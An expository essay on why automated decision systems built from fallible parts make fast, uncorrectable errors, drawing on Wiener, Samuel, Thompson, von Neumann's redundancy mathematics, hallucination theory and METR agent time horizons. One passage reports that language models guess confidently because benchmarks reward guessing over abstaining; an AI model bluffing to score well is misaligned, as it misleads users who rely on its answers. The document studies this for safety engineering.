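# Rapid, Important Decisions by Machines Built from Fallible Components

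## The worry set out as an argument

Automated decision systems are machines that choose an action and carry it out, often without a person approving it first. They disconnect power lines, trade shares, brake cars and classify radar echoes as threats or non-threats. Engineers have to build these systems from parts that sometimes produce wrong outputs, and many of the systems act within a second. A long-standing worry in computing, and a more recent one in AI safety, is that a wrong output will trigger a major action that is over before anyone can correct it.

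In an invented case, a chemical plant uses a program to protect a reactor vessel. The program's goal is the one the owners and workers want, which is to prevent an explosion and otherwise leave the process alone. A worker flushing a nearby pipe sends a short pulse of pressure past the sensor. The program classifies the pulse as the start of a runaway reaction and opens a valve that dumps the whole batch into cold water, all in less than a second. An operator comparing the pressure reading with the temperature gauge would have found nothing wrong, but the batch is ruined before the operator has time to check.

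### Error, wrong goals and sabotage

The program made a wrong judgement even though it had the right goal and nobody had attacked the plant. Perfect security and a perfect goal would not have prevented the error. If an angry employee had fed a false signal to the sensor, the fault would have been sabotage, and the remedy would have been better security. If the designers had rewarded the program for every emergency it handled, it might have learned to dump good batches, and the remedy would have been a different reward.

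Researchers at Google DeepMind draw similar lines. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, separate misuse, where a user sets out to do harm, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and both of these from mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line, burns it out and causes a blackout. (They also have a fourth group, structural risks, for slow harms in which no single person or system is at fault.)

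They use "know" very broadly, to cover anything a system could in principle predict from what is in the model or its training. Their boundary between mistakes and misalignment therefore differs slightly from the one between error and wrong goals. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group counts as misaligned, even if nobody gave it that aim and it has no aims of its own. The chemical plant case could fall on either side. If nothing in the program's data could have distinguished a flushed pipe from a runaway reaction, the dump was a mistake in their sense. If the data could have distinguished them but training produced a bad rule anyway, they might well call it misalignment. The cause matters less to someone worried about fast action, since the valve opens in both cases and a better goal would not have kept it shut.

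### The basic terms

A *component* is any part of a decision system whose output another part relies on. The pressure sensor, the chip, the program and the valve are all components, and so is an operator whose reading goes into the log. Many components use *heuristics*, shortcuts that usually give a good answer quickly but carry no guarantee. One example is "a sharp rise in pressure means a runaway reaction", which is usually true.

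The program at the plant holds a *key position*, a place in a system where one component's output can trigger a large action without independent confirmation. Whether a component holds a key position depends on the system's layout and has little to do with how capable the component is. If the engineers had wired the valve to open only when pressure and temperature rose together, the same program would not have held a key position, and its error would have produced only a log entry.

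Dumping the batch is an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. The definition includes cost because someone willing to pay enough can put almost anything right. The plant can, for example, make another batch.

Whether an error can be corrected in time depends on two intervals. The *time to harm* is the time from the wrong output to irreversible damage, here about a second. The *time to correct* is the time needed to notice the error, decide what to do and stop its effects. Suppose the operator needs two minutes. If the time to correct is longer than the time to harm, the correction comes too late, however competent the operator is.

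### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the point about time in a December 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand any machine eventually. But the machine may finish its task long before they do, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall and reacts too late to avoid hitting it.

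Wiener added that an off switch is not enough, because the person beside it also needs to know when to press it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. One of his cases also shows that the machine need not be fast to be dangerous, if the time to correct is longer than the time to harm. A bottle factory running at maximum output can bankrupt its owner, who learns from a warehouse of unsaleable bottles that production should have stopped six months earlier.

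Wiener's conclusion was mostly about goals. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He imagined a machine trained on war games that would win on points while losing the country. But his observation about speed also applies when the purpose is right and the machine's judgement is wrong, because nobody can interrupt that action either.

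Arthur Samuel of IBM answered in *Science* that September. Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers, and Wiener had cited programs of this kind as evidence that machines escape their makers' control, because they could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man."

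Samuel's argument has some force against the fear of machines with wills of their own, but it barely addresses error. Even if he is entirely right that the program at the chemical plant has no will or intention except what its programmers gave it, the batch is still in the water. The one exception he allowed was "an infrequent case of malfunctioning." He did not say in that passage how infrequent, and "malfunctioning" is too narrow a word, because a machine can work exactly as its makers specified and still be wrong.

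Samuel's own program is a good example. He estimated that a complete search of checkers would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move and take some 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. So the program used a heuristic, looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached. Wiener remarked that such programs were clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy throughout and it fitted a nearly empty board badly. The moves were poor even though the aim was to win, as the programmer intended, and nothing had broken.

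Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and objected to people blaming the computer for human failings. Yet in the same comments he quoted Wiener's 1952 view that machines threaten people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and judged it still valid. He also said the computer was a million times as fast as the brain. With those two remarks, he came close to granting the worry about error.

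### Fox and the urgent decision

By the late 1980s the machines were expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply it to new cases. In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, Fox (1990) described the conditions such programs would meet in medicine and industrial process control, where decisions may be urgent while the information is incomplete, and the decision maker may not even know the options. Fox reported growing concern about catastrophic errors and, worse, about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. This adds to Wiener's point about time, because people who can't find out why a valve opened can't prevent it from happening again, however long they have.

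A working party chaired by Margaret Boden reported on these systems in 1989, and Fox cites its report for the calls to restrict unsupervised systems where safety is at stake. Hawkins, reviewing the report in *Book reviews*, stressed the danger of military systems that act with no human authority in the decision loop, since errors there do the most harm and secrecy hides the work from the public. Nicholls, also reviewing it in *Book reviews*, noted that designers make expert systems seem natural and human, which makes a wrong answer more plausible than the same answer from an ordinary program. Plausible errors take longer to notice, and so longer to correct.

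Fox wanted safeguards rather than a ban. He wanted decision procedures that still work on poor data, recognise when a decision is needed and what kind it is, and revise the options as new information comes in. He also wanted people to be able to trace the reasons for an error, and a skilled supervisor to be able to override the system "where it is practical and appropriate". That qualifier matters because an override is practical only if the supervisor can use it before the harm is done, and in the urgent cases that Fox began with there may be no time.

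### The argument in numbered steps

The nearest forerunner of a full argument is *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an undated Cold War article that Thompson wrote with the group Computing and Social Responsibility. Its title comes from an incident in October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland reported a missile attack on the United States. Officers needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the radar had picked up the rising moon. By the time of the article, both sides had missiles in Europe about eight minutes from their targets, so a check that long would have ended well after the missiles landed.

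Thompson granted that the hardware might be reliable and the software might match its specification perfectly. He argued that the system would still be fallible, because its designers cannot list in advance every situation it will meet, and with missiles there is no second chance to fix the list. He concluded that such systems must never operate without human supervision. The argument below leaves out that conclusion and covers every sort of component fault, from a broken chip to a bad rule.

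1. Every component of a decision system is sometimes wrong.
2. Redundancy (using several components for one job) and checking remove many of these errors but not all, so the system as a whole is sometimes wrong.
3. Some components hold key positions.
4. Some actions are complete before anyone can correct them.
5. Therefore some large errors will occur, and nobody will correct them in time.

The conclusion follows only if premises 2 to 4 are true of the same decisions. At least one component in a key position must sometimes be wrong in a way that the checks miss, and the action it sets off must be too fast to correct. Otherwise, the errors that survive checking might all be in harmless places, and the actions too fast to correct might all be small. "Will occur" also assumes that the system faces critical decisions repeatedly. A system that faces only one may well get it right, so in that case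 the premises establish only a chance of disaster.

### From "some" to "too many"

The conclusion is weak even when tightened. Let *N* be the number of decisions a system makes in a year, *r* the share that are wrong after all checking, and *s* the share of those wrong decisions that set off a large action nobody can stop in time. The expected number of large uncorrected errors per year is *N* × *r* × *s*. The premises establish only that none of the three is zero.

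If one wrong decision in a hundred does large, uncorrectable damage, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets one in a million wrong after checking will cause such damage about once in 100,000 years. Under the same assumption, a system that makes ten million decisions a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong after checking will cause it ten times a year. All five steps of the argument hold for both systems, yet few people would object to the first system.

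The error rate has to be considered together with the harm each error does and the benefit of running the system. Thompson (1985) did this in a footnote to *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, where he measured risk as probability times harm and called the tolerable level a moral and political decision. He judged the risk of an automated power grid probably tolerable, since past performance was good and a blackout kills few people. He judged the risk of launching nuclear missiles automatically on a warning intolerable. He rated the chance of failure there as high because nobody can test such a system realistically, but strictly, that makes the chance unknown. His verdict may still hold because the harm would be so large, but it then rests on the size of that harm and on ignorance of the failure rate.

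Shah and colleagues think the number is low for the worst outcomes. They find it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could do severe harm, meaning harm that matters to humanity as a whole. They argue that defences built to withstand deliberate attackers should also stop accidents, and that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They make exceptions for research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology and for military uses, where competition may push people to deploy a system despite the risk. This is a serious objection to premises 3 and 4 for the most severe harms, but it applies much less to a ruined factory or a regional blackout. The estimate also assumes that people will keep applying the same precautions to AI systems. One precaution that Shah and colleagues recommend is to keep AI out of extreme-stakes situations,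 which amounts to not giving it the key positions.

Thompson's last step, that a person should decide instead, does not follow either. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program at the chemical plant dumps a good batch once every five years, at a cost of $200,000 each time, or $40,000 a year. A real runaway reaction happens once every fifty years and, unless the batch is dumped, bursts the vessel in twenty seconds and does $100 million of damage, not counting deaths. If an operator who needs two minutes to respond controlled the valve instead, the plant would save $40,000 a year on spoiled batches but lose an average of $2 million a year to explosions that the program would have prevented.

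Different figures would reverse the answer, and people make errors too, so each case needs its own comparison. Sometimes neither the person nor the program is good enough. In 1985 Thompson doubted that any system, "human, artifact or hybrid", could rationally be asked to judge a missile attack and order the reply within eight minutes. The remaining option is to extend the deadline. A vessel strong enough to hold a runaway reaction for ten minutes would give the operator time to check the temperature gauge, so the program would no longer need to open the valve by itself.

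## Why every component makes some errors

The argument requires only that every component has some chance of being wrong and that nobody can reduce that chance to zero. An individual component may never make an error. A relay, for example, may switch correctly for thirty years and be scrapped without having produced one wrong output. But even a small chance of error matters when there are enough components. If a pressure sensor gives a false reading once in a million hours on average, a company running 1,000 of them all year accumulates 8.76 million sensor-hours and should expect about nine false readings.

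### Five kinds of error

The valve at the chemical plant could open wrongly for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

A *random hardware fault* is a physical failure in a part that was sound when it left the factory. Computers store numbers as binary digits, and an electrical disturbance can flip one of them, though the memory may work normally afterwards. For example, a pressure of 4 bar, stored as 00000100, could become 01000100, which is 68, and cause the program to dump the batch.

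A *design or programming fault* is present from the start and produces the same wrong output whenever its conditions arise. Suppose the programmer defined a sharp rise as any jump of 3 bar or more within a second. When a technician replaces the sensor while the reactor is running, the reading jumps from 0 to 4 bar and the valve opens. The valve will open at every such replacement until someone rewrites the rule.

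A *misapplied heuristic* is one used in a case it does not fit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Two words are often enough. But "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both. The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

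A trained model can also make errors on inputs unlike its training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This question may be rare in the training text, and some models get it wrong, presumably because lead is heavier in most comparisons of the two.

The remaining kind of error is a *false belief about the situation*, where "belief" means only information that the machine holds and acts on. Suppose the plant has a lower pressure limit for cleaning than for production. A worker finishes cleaning and starts a new batch but forgets to turn the switch back to production. The sensor reads correctly, the program has no bug and the limit is right for cleaning, but the program dumps the batch because it is still applying the cleaning limit during production.

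Real incidents often combine these. When the Greenland radar mistook the moon for missiles, the error involved both a gap in the design and a false belief about the situation.

### Limits of time, information and foresight

Engineers can reduce all five. Memory that corrects flipped digits, more testing, more varied training data and better sensors all help, but each has a limit.

Time limits how thoroughly a program can be tested. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A mathematical proof is much stronger than testing because it can cover every input, but it shows only that the program matches its specification. If the plant's specification is "open the valve on any jump of 3 bar", a program can satisfy it and still dump the batch every time a sensor is replaced.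 To prevent this, someone has to foresee the replacement when writing the specification. Thompson made the same point about missile warning systems.

Time limits how much computation can go into a decision, as well as how much testing can be done. Kalai and colleagues point out that some problems are computationally too hard even for an AI with superhuman abilities. Such an AI has to guess or decline if it is asked to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key.

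Missing information causes errors that no amount of computing can remove. Suppose that nine in ten pressure pulses with the same sensor reading come from flushed pipes and one in ten comes from a runaway reaction. A program that always opens the valve will be wrong nine times in ten, while one that never opens it will be wrong only one time in ten, but each of those errors is an explosion. The choice between the two policies depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A perfect reasoner with the same sensor would face the same choice, so adding a temperature gauge would help more than improving the program.

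Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, built a theory of decision making around such limits and called it *bounded rationality*. Todd's *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines* traces the opposite idea, unbounded rationality, to an intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. This intelligence would know every force and the position of every object, and be uncertain of nothing. Real decision makers have limited time, knowledge and attention, so in Simon's words they "must use approximate methods to handle most tasks." They recognise familiar cases, search for a while, and stop by a simple rule, such as taking the first option that is good enough.

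The second half of Simon's theory, which Todd thinks later researchers neglected, is that how well an approximate method works depends as much on the environment as on the mind using it. A rule that ignores most of the available information can do well if the information it uses is what matters in that environment.

A machine can't get around these limits by calculating when further search stops being worthwhile, because the calculation takes more thinking than it saves. Gigerenzer and Todd show this in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* with Charles Darwin's list of reasons for and against marriage. Before considering a third consequence of marrying, Darwin would have had to estimate what it might be, how likely and how good it was, and whether it could change the decision. He would also have had to estimate the value of the time this took, which he could have spent dissecting barnacles, and then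 the value of the time spent on that estimate. A machine with one second to act faces the same regress, and every calculation about how long to think uses up part of the second.

### When a simple rule does better

All this might suggest that heuristics are the weak parts of a system and that engineers should replace them with fuller calculation wherever they can. Gigerenzer, Todd and their colleagues have the best evidence against that conclusion. Gigerenzer and Todd describe a hospital in San Diego that measured up to 19 things about each heart attack patient on admission. Leo Breiman and colleagues designed a decision tree that sorts the same patients into high and low risk with at most three questions:

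1. Is the systolic blood pressure below 91? If so, the patient is at high risk.
2. If not, is the patient younger than 62.5? If so, the risk is low.
3. If not, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat? If so, the risk is high, and otherwise low.

The tree ignores at least 16 measurements, and its result is the same whether a patient is 63 or 90. Yet it classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that used far more of the data.

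The explanation is overfitting. A method with many adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in the data from the patients it was built on, and these won't recur in the next patient. A rule that uses only the strongest cues is less likely to pick up noise. Todd adds that strong cues tend to stay informative when circumstances change, so a simple rule can carry over to new cases better than an elaborate one. The advantage therefore depends on a few cues carrying most of the information, and it should be largest when data are scarce or noisy. Todd also warns that a rule may work in one domain and fail in another. For example, the blood pressure cut-off of 91 would put some healthy small children in the high-risk group, because their normal pressure is lower.

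Gigerenzer and Todd call each of the hospital's cues an uncertain predictor at best, so the heart attack tree must misclassify some patients. But a fallible method can still be the best one available. If a three-question rule is wrong for 8 patients in 100 and an elaborate method is wrong for 10, a hospital that rejects the rule for being fallible will harm more people. The rule is also faster, and a doctor can recheck three answers in seconds, which shortens the time to correct an error. Anyone who objects to a heuristic in a key position therefore has to name the alternative and give its error rate. The heart attack tree beat some of the complex methods, but not all of them.

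### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to estimate how probable any piece of text is, and they use those estimates to write. People call their plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The first stage of training produces a *base model*. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will usually state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

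Their proof compares writing statements with the easier job of judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Let *E* be the number of plausible falsehoods and *V* the number of valid statements. Anyone can use a base model to answer the quiz, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E* and rejecting it otherwise. If a share *q* of the quiz answers are wrong, then the share of false statements in the model's own writing is at least

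2*q* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The last term measures calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. Here *δ* is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training text.

Both ways of getting a quiz item wrong produce the factor of two. If the model accepts a falsehood, it writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/*E*. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the quiz, so the error counts at least twice as much in the writing. Alternatively, the model may reject true statements that make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the quiz. If it is well calibrated, it puts about 10% of its own probability on rejected statements. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/*E*, so when valid statements are few compared with falsehoods, nearly all of that 10% must fall on falsehoods.

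Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so *V*/*E* is small, and nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. For birthdays missing from the training text, the quiz answers can be little better than coin tosses. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. It should still get Einstein's birthday right, because that appears so often.

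Other errors disappear when the model improves. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Reasoning can fix this kind of error because a word's spelling contains everything needed to count its letters, but it can't supply a birthday that was not in the model's training data.

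The theorem is about base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it answered from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be a poor model of language, so ordinary pretraining does not produce one.

Companies train base models further, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that many falsehoods survive because of how developers grade models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points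 for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better, while a guess with a 95% chance scores 0.5.

Answering "I don't know" works well when a user asks for someone's birthday, because the user can look it up. It helps less when a program controls the valve on a reactor that will burst in twenty seconds. If the program abstains, the valve is still either open or shut, and that position can be wrong.

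### How small error rates compound

A machine doing a long task depends on many outputs in a row. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99 and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. The chance of having had no failures falls below one half at the 69th step. For a 99% chance of completing all 100 steps, each step could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

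The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that all steps are equally reliable, that the errors are independent and that nobody catches any of them. The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a check after each step finds some share of the errors and the machine then repairs them perfectly:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
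| 50% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.99 |

A check that misses one error in ten therefore turns a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. But the check has to happen before the error does damage, and the checker also makes errors, some of which it may share with the component it checks.

The chance of finishing a task also depends on whether steps fail independently. If every step fails in one task out of 100, because the machine cannot handle that type of task, and the other 99 go perfectly, each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average. But the chance of finishing a task is 0.99, instead of 0.37 with independent failures. The failures are harder to repair, though, because a step in the bad task will fail again when repeated.

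AI agents fall somewhere between these two patterns. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, usually runs an agent six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent built on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some of its failures. Six successes are also weaker evidence of reliability than they look, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting all six runs right.

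### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI agent has a given chance of success. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is strong evidence of capability, but the figure describes how difficult the tasks are and does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 27 hours. It is also based on a 50% chance of success, so the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

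Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's late-2025 figures for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be 93 minutes rather than 27. On the same assumption, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about 23 minutes at 99%, and Opus 4.5's steeper drop suggests that even this may be too long.

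These numbers are rough. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that range, so a slight change in reliability could change the horizon greatly.

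The tasks are also forgiving. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they are too unrealistic to tell us much, and cites METR's admission that very few of them penalize mistakes. An agent whose code fails a test can usually read the error message and try again, which puts it in the lower rows of the table above, whereas a program that opens a valve gets no second attempt. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the tasks tell us little, because a measure can track rising capability well and still be a poor guide to dependability.

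Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. Part of the gap may come from how the tasks are timed, since Naam notes that specialists in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times. But some of the gap is probably real. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)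 tried six models on actual work at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The failure rates that matter for a key position are even harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. METR's evaluation of a model takes about 1,000 runs, and even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000.

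## How far redundancy can make up for faulty components

When testers cannot show that one component fails rarely enough, engineers can install several and let them vote. Under the argument's second premise, this removes many errors, but some remain. How many remain depends mostly on whether the components go wrong on the same occasions.

Suppose that a pressure sensor at the chemical plant raises a false alarm in 1% of pipe flushes and misses 1% of runaway reactions. Suppose also that the sensors make independent errors, so that one sensor's being wrong makes another's being wrong no more likely. The engineers could then wire the valve in several ways:

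| Arrangement | Good batch dumped during a flush | Runaway reaction missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, valve opens only if both raise the alarm | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, valve opens if either raises the alarm | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, valve opens if at least two raise the alarm | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A second sensor reduces one kind of error and nearly doubles the other. A vote among three reduces both.

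### A vote with a fallible voter

Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the chance that each of three components is wrong. A two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two components are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), because any one of the three could be the one that is right. It also fails if all three are wrong, which has probability η³. The sum is

3η² − 2η³

If each component is wrong 1% of the time, the vote is wrong 0.03% of the time, about 34 times less often than a single component. The advantage shrinks as the components get worse. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong more than half the time, the vote is wrong more often than a single component.

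The device that counts the votes can also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the consequences in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, recorded in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952). He treated error "as an essential part of the process under consideration" and asked how reliable a machine could be if every part sometimes misfired. For simplicity, he assumed that each part fails with the same probability ε (epsilon) on every operation, independently of the other parts.

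If the voter fails with probability ε, the output is wrong in two cases. Either the majority is wrong and the voter works, or the majority is right and the voter fails. Together these have probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the three components are each wrong 1% of the time and the voter 0.1% of the time, the output is wrong about 0.13% of the time. Even three perfect components would leave the error at 0.1%, because of the voter. Von Neumann pointed out that this limit applies to any machine whose answer comes out on a single line, since the machine cannot be more reliable than the last component, which produces the answer. Even if the plant had three sensors and three programs, they would all act through one valve.

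### The threshold of one in six

In a long computation, errors from one step feed into the next. Suppose every step includes a vote on three results from the step before, and each voter fails 8% of the time. If the first inputs are wrong 1% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 8.0% after one vote, 9.5% after two and 10.1% after three. The rate then levels off at about 10.7%, which von Neumann rounded to 10%.

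With components that fail 8% of the time, the votes hold the final error at 10%. Without them, the error would keep growing. Von Neumann gave the example of a memory that holds one yes-or-no digit by passing it round a loop, with a chance ε of flipping it on each cycle. If ε is 8%, the digit is wrong 41% of the time after ten cycles. After many more, it is as likely to be wrong as right, and the memory contains no information about the original digit.

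The level at which the error settles is the solution of an equation, found by setting the error after a vote equal to the error before it:

½ × (1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

If ε is greater than 1/6, the quantity under the square root is negative and there is no such level. With voters that fail 20% of the time, an initial error of 1% becomes 20%, then 26%, then 30%, and gradually approaches 50%. Redundancy of this kind can therefore hold the error steady only if components fail less than one time in six, however many copies the designer adds.

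This calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the three inputs to every component should be identical. That is true of components that compare copies, but others do the machine's actual work, such as combining a pressure alarm with a temperature alarm. In those components a single wrong input can make the output wrong, so errors add up instead of being outvoted. Von Neumann therefore designed a machine that alternates working components with voting ones, and proved that it keeps errors under control if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time. At that limit, about 6% of the outputs are wrong. To reduce this to 2%, each component can fail at most 0.41% of the time.

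Von Neumann did not regard the 0.73% limit as fundamental, since extra votes at each step would relax it. The number of components was a bigger problem, because it triples with every additional step in the longest chain of operations. A computation 160 steps deep would need 3<sup>160</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup>, times as many components. He compared this with the number of electrons in the universe and called the procedure impractical.

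### Bundles of wires

His alternative was *multiplexing*, in which each signal travels on a bundle of wires. In his example, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Many copies of each component process the bundle in parallel, and a restoring stage then reduces the share of wrong wires. One version of this stage takes a majority vote within each group of three wires. If 10% of the wires are wrong before the vote, the earlier formula gives about 2.8% wrong after it.

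Multiplexing carries each signal on a bundle of wires, so no single component produces the answer and the last component's reliability no longer limits the machine's. If each component fails 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, a bundle of 5,000 in a few per million, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one per billion. If components fail more than 1.07% of the time, however, no bundle is large enough to make the result reliable.

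The redundancy required is less than 3<sup>160</sup> but still large. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, that was allowed one error every eight hours. It would need bundles of about 14,000 wires, and about 42,000 components in place of each original one. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable. He thought this much redundancy was impractical with the technology of 1952, but conceivable with parts as small as nerve cells.

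Even if a bundle of 14,000 wires perfectly carries the signal to open the valve at the plant, some device has to turn that signal into one movement of one valve, and the outcome depends on that device. A second valve would make the plant more likely to dump a batch when it should, but also more likely to dump a good batch, as with the sensors in the table.

The wires must also be shuffled thoroughly between stages. Von Neumann warned that if the same wires are repeatedly connected to the same components, an error can return to where it began and persist, and errors may reinforce each other instead of cancelling. All his results depend on the components failing independently. He called the assumption of a single constant failure rate unrealistic, since the rate may vary with the inputs, with age and between components, and he left the more realistic case for later.

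### Failures with a shared cause

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several components fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a specification. A few such failures are enough to undo most of the benefit of redundancy.

Take two units that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, they fail together in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared power supply. The shared cause strikes in 0.1% of cases. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each unit, coincide in about 0.008%. The two units therefore fail together in about 0.11% of cases, eleven times as often as the independent pair. Further units make almost no difference:

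| Number of units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

Separating the power supplies would be a better use of the money than buying a third unit. If only a twentieth of the failures shared a cause, two units would fail together in about 0.06% of cases.

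Shared causes are also easy to miss in testing. In 1,000 trials, each of these units would fail about ten times, but there is about a one-in-three chance that they would never fail together. A tester could then easily conclude that the units' failures were independent and multiply 1% by 1% to estimate how often both would fail.

Components can fail together even if they share no parts, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modelled this for software in 1985, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their model to AI models that check each other's code. The chance that two components fail together is the product of their failure rates plus a *covariance*, which is positive when the inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two programs have no bug in common and don't influence each other. Neither fails on the 90%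 of inputs that are easy, and each fails on a tenth of the rest, so each has a failure rate of 1%. They fail together on one in a hundred of the hard inputs, which is 0.1% of all inputs, ten times the 0.01% given by multiplying their failure rates.

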